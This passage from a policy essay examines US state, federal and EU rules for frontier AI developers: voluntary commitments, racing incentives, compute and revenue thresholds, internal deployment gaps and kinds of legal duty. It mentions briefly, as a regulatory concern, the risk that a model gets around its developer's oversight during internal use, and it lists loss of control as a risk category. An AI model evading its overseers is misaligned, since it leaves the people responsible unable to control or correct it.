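Governments have tried to strengthen these promises by getting companies to make them jointly and in public. In 2023, 15 companies made commitments to the Biden administration, including having people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers only models more powerful than any available at the time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but more than three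 years later, Congress has not passed any.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for government review of new models. Three days later, OpenAI became the first named frontier developer to commit publicly, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026). Under the resulting framework, companies can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). Developer A uses its model internally for 70 days, so officials would first see it after about 40 days. If the company never planned to release the model, officials might not see it at all.

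The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities goes further. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and prevent it from hacking other systems.
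2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

These promises apply to development decisions, which the June order largely leaves alone. But Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they create no new regulatory requirements, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

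Supporters disagree about what the accord is for. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves some questions open. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord allows for later legislation.

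The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do. The last column below shows how much an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Promise | What could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has a team |
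| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

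There is no penalty for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". The White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is also softer for the board meeting, which companies "will aim to" hold. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

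The bigger weakness is that each company writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met standards that were much too low. The deadlines are still an improvement, because from January 1 a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company who its auditor is. Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to answer easily, since both announced embedded outside evaluators in the fall.

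Within a day, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies made further promises by agreeing to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Why a careful company may still hurry

Anthropic said it could not keep its promise to pause while its competitors had made no such promise. A simple model shows why a company might think this way. Suppose Developer A has one rival, Developer B, and each can be cautious and spend 70 days on checks, or be fast and skip them. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means the company likes the outcome more.

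| | Developer B is cautious | Developer B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A is cautious** | A scores 4, B scores 4 | A scores 1, B scores 3 |
| **Developer A is fast** | A scores 3, B scores 1 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

If the law requires company B to be cautious, company A gets a payoff of 4 by being cautious and 3 by being fast, so it prefers caution. If B is free to be fast and chooses to be, A gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by being fast, so it chooses to be fast too. B faces the same payoffs. Both companies would rather be cautious together, but if each expects the other to be fast, both will be fast.

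A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let p be the probability that B is cautious. Caution gives A an average score of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and speed gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Caution is better only if p is more than one half. A promise from B might raise p above one half, but a legal duty that A expects a regulator to enforce would probably raise it further.

Promises work less well when overtaking a cautious rival is very profitable. Suppose a company that is fast while the other is cautious scores 5 instead of 3. Each company then does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both score 2 when they could have scored 4. Even if A fully believed B's promise to be cautious, A would still choose to be fast. A penalty for speed of more than one point would make caution the better choice whatever the other company does.

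It is unclear which version is closer to reality. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, which suggests they would be cautious if others were. OpenAI wants developers to act together and governments to change the incentives, although it has also promised to work on voluntary standards "with or without government support". But a company that planned to overtake its rivals would have reason to say the same things. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, argued in 2024 that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. If they are right, promises alone won't keep companies cautious.

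Even in the more hopeful version, companies need to know what their rivals are doing. The Joint Commitment does little to help them find out, because its auditors report to each company's own board committee and none of the four layers requires a company to show the findings to rivals or the public.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the model, since the company paused without waiting for anyone else. One explanation is that the table leaves out the damage a company does to itself. After a public break-in, a second one could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so caution may be in the company's interest even if rivals move fast. This incentive could easily fade as people forget the first break-in.

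### The case against making the promises binding

The best argument for voluntary rules is that companies can change them quickly. On September 28, eight days after its model reached the internet, OpenAI published guidelines for safety documentation during training and said it expected them to evolve. No legislature can work that fast. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological advances had helped make an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Dean Ball, who supports regulating frontier developers, has argued that California's law is better for not prescribing technical standards, because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to choose them.

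But a developer that is free to improve its own rules can also abandon them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A law could require developers to meet a goal and leave the technical methods to people who can update them. The argument about speed is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but not a reason to go without one. Gallagher compares this division of work to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Nothing like this exists for AI yet.

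Critics also worry that fixed rules favor companies that are already large. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law whose requirements would include risk assessments and outside testing. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to serve its own interests (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

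Sacks's charge has some merit. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of Developer A's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. Legislators can exempt smaller companies, but a small company might still build a dangerous model, particularly if it can copy the abilities of a stronger one. Voluntary rules don't avoid the problem either, since the six companies that agreed to meet regularly to establish standards under the Joint Commitment include some of the richest in the industry. ARI argues that companies should advise on the rules but that the government should have the final say. The charge is a good reason to look closely at who writes a law, but it doesn't show that the law would be bad.

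The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. A US law can't directly bind a developer that trains and uses its models in China, so Developer B in the table above might remain free to hurry. Trump defended his refusal to slow down by saying that the United States was "leading China by a lot".

How much a law would reduce any US lead over China depends on what it requires. If that lead were 180 days and Chinese developers never waited, one 70-day delay would use up 39% of it, and three would use up all of it. This is a serious argument against long compulsory waits for every model, but a weak one against requiring developers to keep records, report incidents or check that a test environment is really offline, which take little time. Better security could even protect the lead by making a model's weights harder to steal. Voluntary pauses have the same drawback as compulsory ones because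 neither slows Chinese companies. An international agreement could help. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, but this falls far short of an agreement to slow down together.

Antitrust law complicates voluntary coordination. An agreement among competitors to delay their products may reduce customers' choice or raise prices, and courts may treat it as illegal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting in September. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

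Companies' public support for a slowdown doesn't prove that they agreed with each other to slow down, but the risk of an antitrust lawsuit could discourage them from even discussing it. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies could obey it without making an agreement with each other.

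## Choosing which developers and which decisions the law covers

A law that binds every frontier developer has to define the term. Legislators can cover anyone who trains a model above a certain size, or anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. Or they can single out the companies at the frontier and supervise anything dangerous those companies do. They must also decide which of a developer's decisions trigger a duty.

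### Why the company may be the best target

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company, an approach they call entity-based regulation, and compare it to financial regulation. US law regulates medicines one product at a time. A drug takes years to develop, and little its maker does can make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law regulates many banks as institutions. A frontier developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and customers depend on how well it runs them.

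Some of the danger has little to do with any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign state steals it, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such a theft. Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own safety tests, but together they could be a serious threat.

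The sample law's $1 billion spending test covers a developer that spent that much in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one, so newcomers are covered before they have spent the money. Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than training methods, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

A company could try to escape the law by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law already addresses this tactic. Banking regulators test for common control, and labor law can treat linked firms as a single employer. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt to hide one would be obvious. Their argument is convincing if legislators draft carefully. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, adds up the money of affiliated companies,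 but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns a developer directly, though a court would probably treat the omission as a drafting error.

The more serious objection is that a small developer might build something dangerous. Abilities could spread until a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies would not be enough then, and they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack, and they would still regulate the largest developers, whose models would pose risks that nobody else's did.

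California's legislators also put off the problem of smaller developers. In the findings of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law of September 2025, they wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting is reasonable while the largest developers stay far ahead. But distillation shortens their lead, and a legislature that waits for a small company to catch up may have only months to respond.

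### Compute thresholds and what they miss

The enacted laws combine the approaches, using computing power to decide who counts as a frontier developer and money to decide who bears the heavier duties. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to meet objections.

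New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, and its amended form takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Training compute was a good way to decide which developers to regulate when lawmakers first chose it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes how larger pre-training runs improved models so reliably that companies could roughly forecast the result. Few companies could afford such runs, so regulators knew whom to watch. By early 2025, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and had begun looking for other ways to improve their models.

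OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, shows the difficulty. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before it answered, and the model did better when it had more time to reason. The computing used for that reasoning happens after training, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't count it. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

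SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. But it isn't always clear what to count. Suppose the developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems. SB 53 does not mention practice problems, and the total is 1.05 × 10^26 with them and 9.5 × 10^25 without them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about failed runs and about models that keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could count differently, and a developer could plan its runs to stay just below the threshold.

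Automated research could make compute an even worse guide. If Developer A's model produced a training method ten times as efficient, the company could build an equally capable successor with 3 × 10^25 operations. The successor would fall below California's threshold but above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Someone therefore has to update the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Under the law, it must aim for definitions that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would let the official keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. The more worrying possibility is that dangerous models could come to need less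 computing, and the official would be unable to respond.

Revenue has a different weakness, because a company can raise billions of dollars from investors and have almost nothing to sell. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer is "large" if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same sponsors, under which a company with revenue of $50 million or less is not a frontier developer at all.

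A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would escape the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act and every frontier-developer duty in the draft. Yet it might use its models only internally, and product law already handles internal use worst. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test has no revenue condition, so it would cover such a laboratory.

### The decisions that can trigger a duty

A law could apply as early as when a developer plans to train a model. The main historical example is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

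An early text of SB 1047, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have let a developer decide before training whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". The developer would have had to predict what a model that didn't exist yet would be unable to do. The final version dropped the exemption and would have required, before training, a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. It makes sense to require these early because they depend much less on knowing how the model will turn out.

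In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He commissioned an expert report instead, and SB 53 draws heavily on it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including those that applied before training.

The start of training still has some legal significance under SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run for which it intends to use enough computing power to cross the law's threshold, so it can't avoid that status by pausing the run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. New York's law applies slightly earlier, requiring a large developer to file a statement of its owners and contacts with the state's financial regulator before it develops a frontier model in the state. The developer doesn't need the regulator's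 permission, but the filing gives the regulator someone to contact.

The EU's rules have the clearest triggers for oversight once training has begun. Besides the notification at 10^25 operations, the Code of Practice calls for new evaluations when a model's training compute, the computing power it uses to run, or its access to tools changes enough. Developers can measure compute during training and plan checkpoints in advance, but it is much harder to judge which new tool should trigger an evaluation.

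SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it reviews risks when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". If 50 engineers with access to the company's whole codebase try out a model, the developer might call it an experiment while a regulator might call it extensive use. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by dropping the word.

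A newer federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of the three frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026.

Research automation is the newest and least developed trigger for coverage. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their own successors. Federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed. The SAFE AI Act would go further, allowing limits on the pace of such research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) names self-improving AI as a challenge that California has yet to meet.

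A trigger based on automation needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. Suppose a law applied once AI wrote half of a company's research code without human review. The company could stay under that threshold by having engineers approve changes they had barely read. Regulators don't yet know which measure to use, so it is better to start by asking companies for several figures and the methods behind them, as the monitoring bill does.

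Release is the easiest decision for outsiders to see. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. SB 53 requires only that the developer publish a report by the time of release. Neither rule would cover a model that its developer never intended to release.

The start of internal deployment looks like the best point for the most demanding checks. Evaluators can test the model by then, and it has not yet had months of access to the company's code and computers. Any earlier duties could then be light ones, such as registration, security and a plan. The weakness is that a regulator has to recognize when internal deployment begins.

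### The gaps around internal deployment

Kwon and Casper examined this problem in January 2026. They compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps:

1. **Unclear scope.** A developer may be able to describe internal use as research, or as something short of "extensive" use, and so avoid the duties.
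2. **Fixed checks on changing models.** A law may require a review at set times while the company alters the model every day.
3. **Missing information.** Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do.

A model can change a lot between checks, even under a strict timetable. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, the model might be able to do far more than it could when the company tested it. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the company decide what counts as a substantial change, and each day's work may fall short of that on its own. The state receives a summary every three months, and by then the model has changed again.

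European regulators also get little information. A provider that follows the EU's Code must write a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market, but Kwon and Casper find that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mostly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. New York's register helps only a little, because it lists developers, not their models.

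Kwon and Casper suggest defining internal deployment by what a model does. Duties could begin when the company relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This test would cover the right cases, but the regulator would depend on the company to report them. Duties could instead begin once a developer had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. A regulator could check that more easily, but a model might do a lot of harmless work and pass the limit, or cause a disaster within hours, before reaching it. Legislators could apply the duties when either test is met, so that a developer that misdescribed its model would still eventually be covered by the compute limit.

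Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest solving the problem of timing by having a developer report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and whenever it made a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially. It wouldn't matter whether the company called this a new model, an update or an experiment. The company would still judge what was "major", but it could no longer avoid a report by leaving the model's name unchanged.

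Some of this has changed since January. New York's amendments, signed in March, gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, which it could presumably use to define "extensively". California gave no comparable power to the agency that oversees SB 53. In Congress, there are now stronger alternatives to the Risk Evaluation Act. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, to address unclear scope, and place evaluators inside companies, to address missing information. However, Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The state laws in force still rely on the developer to decide when its internal use has become serious.

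### Three developers under two laws

The thresholds produce some odd results. Suppose Developer A's rival, Developer B, has trained the same model but has only $300 million in annual revenue. Developer C has as much annual revenue as A but trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, one-sixth as many as A used. All three plan to sell their models in the EU, and none has affiliates.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
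|---|---|---|---|
| **Training operations** | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| **Annual revenue** | $20 billion | $300 million | $20 billion |
| **Status in California** | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Outside the law |
| **When California's duties begin** | At the start of training, with specific duties for internal use | At the start of training, but only for incident reports and honest statements; the main duty begins at release | Never |
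| **Status in the EU** | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
| **When the EU's duties begin** | Within two weeks of knowing the run will reach 10^25 operations | The same | The same |

Developer B is exempt from California's rules on internal use. It could run its model inside the company for 70 days, just as A does, without publishing a safety framework or sending the state a summary of the risks. The model is as dangerous at B as at A, and B may have less money for security. The exemption is a reasonable way to limit compliance costs, but it does not reflect how much risk the model poses.

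B would also keep its exemption for a while after its revenue grew, because California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If B's revenue rose to $3 billion in 2027, the heavier duties would begin in January 2028. But if a company with $20 billion in revenue bought a controlling stake in B, the law would add their revenues. The July FRONTIER Act would treat B as large if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, which is plausible for a company that trains models of this size.

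California's SB 53 does not cover Developer C, whatever its revenue. The threshold is working as intended if C's model is much weaker than A's, but if C has matched A with one-sixth of the computing power, the law has missed a frontier model. SB 53 would cover C if it did more than 5 × 10^25 operations of further training. The FRONTIER Act would exclude C for the same reason as SB 53 does, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would include C if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI development.

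The EU covers all three, but it also covers some models that may be well behind the frontier by now. Its lower threshold helps only if the developer intends to enter the EU market. If C kept its model in California for its own use, it would probably have no development-stage duties there or in the EU.

California could still change which companies its law covers, which Singer and colleagues list among the choices the state faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. Federal law might leave it room to do so. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If Congress passed it as a floor, California could lower its compute threshold to include C, or add a spending test to include B.

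## Writing the duty a developer must meet

Legislators must specify what a law requires of the developers it covers. They can write this duty in four main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | What does the developer do on an ordinary working day? | How would an authority prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Almost nothing, once the document is online and current | Show that the document is missing or omits a required subject |
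| Follow the published framework | Runs the tests and applies the safeguards it promised, and keeps records | Compare the document with test results, access logs and emails |
| Take reasonable care | Weighs risky choices as a careful developer would, and writes down its reasons | Persuade a court, usually with expert witnesses, that a careful developer would have acted differently |
| Meet a government standard | Checks its models and safeguards against the standard | Test the model or inspect the safeguards, and compare the result with the standard |

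The order is approximate, because a lax government standard could demand less than a strict company framework.

### Publishing a framework and following it

A duty only to publish a plan lets outsiders compare companies, but a company could publish an excellent plan and ignore it. California's SB 53 therefore requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to AGORA's copy of the law.

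Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model snapshot for biological weapons risks before engineers can use it. Skipping the test would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. The attorney general could win the case with just the framework and the logs, without a theory of AI risk.

That simplicity disappears when the promise is vague, because a company that has promised to "apply appropriate mitigations" can defend almost anything it does. The duty also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since each precise promise is one more way to break the law. Anthropic's compliance framework, which by Gallagher's account has no binding safeguards, is consistent with this incentive, although the company may have had other reasons for writing it that way.

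Keeping two documents may not protect a company. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A voluntary safety policy could fit that definition, and an attorney general could argue that the company must follow both documents. The company would reply that it must follow only the one it published to satisfy the law, which is probably the better reading.

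A company can also change its framework without anyone's permission. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 does not specify whether the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state laws require a developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects. These include how the developer decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also explain the developer's use of recognized standards, its internal governance and its procedure for updating the framework.

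The other three subjects apply most directly before release:

- **The decision to use a model.** The developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- **Risk from internal use.** It assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
- **Security.** It protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

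The undefined word "extensively" appears only in the first of these. A developer that calls its internal use a small experiment may avoid the formal review, but its framework must still address the risk.

The laws are less clear about a model in training. A company's framework has to cover its "frontier models", and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Developer A reaches that figure about 29 days into its 87-day run. Read literally, the laws don't require A's framework to cover the model before then, even though A became a frontier developer when the run began.

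| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework duty begins** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| **What the framework must describe** | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject | How it "approaches" each subject |
| **Internal deployment** | Review before extensive use; management of risk from any use | The same | The same |
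| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

New York's lawmakers originally wanted a stronger duty. Their 2025 bill would have banned developers from releasing any model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine recounts. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the compromise took much of its wording from California's law.

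The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include the ban. Even if it had stayed, the ban would have done little about internal deployment, because it applied to release and depended on the developer's own finding.

New York kept some advantages over California. The words "in detail" would help the state challenge a framework made up of generalities. The state's financial regulator could probably use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough, though the law firm Davis Polk says this power requires public consultation. The regulator probably could not impose particular safeguards under an act that requires companies to describe their own.

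Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience with frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

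The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company also breaks the law if it has no audit.

An annual audit makes a duty to follow a framework much more credible, because someone outside the company looks at the logs. But the auditor could arrive months after a 70-day internal deployment has ended. The audit also measures compliance with the Illinois framework requirements, so a company that follows a weak plan can pass.

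These laws are becoming a model for others. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. All three enacted laws also require regular summaries of internal risk, and California and Illinois protect whistleblowers.

### What the European Code of Practice adds

The EU AI Act tells providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but says little about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to do it. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out a repeated process:

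1. **Identify the risks.** The company looks for ways its model could cause large-scale harm and writes scenarios for them. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. **Analyze them.** It tests the model, gathers outside information and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria it wrote down in advance.
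4. **Act on the answer.** If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards or restricts the model, then assesses it again.

The acceptance criteria are the most important part. For each listed risk, the company defines measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. One tier might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a known biological weapon. The company then explains which tiers are acceptable and leaves a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

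The Code requires a signatory to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it decides they are. SB 53 requires a company only to describe what it would do at a threshold, and the company could in principle describe very little. But signatories to the Code still choose their own risk tiers, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions.

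Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission in some other adequate way that it meets them. The Commission has said it may ask such companies for more information.

Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a case against Meta, the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act itself. It could use the Code to show what other companies considered feasible, but Meta could argue that its own method worked just as well.

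### Whether any law requires adequate safety

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, calls the state laws necessary steps but makes the main criticism of them, which is that they "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". A developer could write a framework with thresholds so high that no model would reach them, follow it perfectly and comply with the law.

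The texts of the three state laws largely support this. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature hopes that developers will take it but does not require them to. The framework must describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", but the company decides what is adequate.

The one small exception comes from the laws' definition of a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A document that contained no mitigation at all might not meet that definition, and the attorney general could then claim that the company had failed to publish a compliant document. A framework with weak mitigation would probably still qualify.

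The criticism does not apply to the EU AI Act. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, including those from development, and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission can therefore reject a company's safeguards as inadequate. Nobody yet knows how demanding the Commission will be, and a developer with no plans to sell in Europe may escape these duties.

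Defenders of the state laws can also point out that publishing a framework itself puts pressure on a developer. Customers, investors and insurers can read the framework, and a company may have trouble explaining weak plans to them. A published promise can become evidence in a negligence case. These pressures work poorly on internal deployment, which outsiders rarely see.

### Reasonable care and the Senate draft

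A duty of reasonable care is a more flexible way to require adequate safety. The law of negligence already imposes it on almost everyone, but usually only after someone has suffered harm. In a well-known 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution with a burden, B, that is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

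B < P × L

Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and nobody can measure P with any confidence for frontier AI. Courts also consider what others in the industry do, but industry practice isn't decisive. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. A developer therefore couldn't excuse poor security merely by showing that its rivals' security was equally poor.

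This duty would affect many small, everyday choices that no framework covers. For example, before giving a model access to the company's source code, a manager would have to ask what could go wrong and what it would cost to prevent it. Proving a breach would be slow and expensive, because each side would bring experts who disagreed about the probability of harm.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and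 send government auditors to test its products. The government could then act before anyone was hurt, which would remove the worst feature of negligence law.

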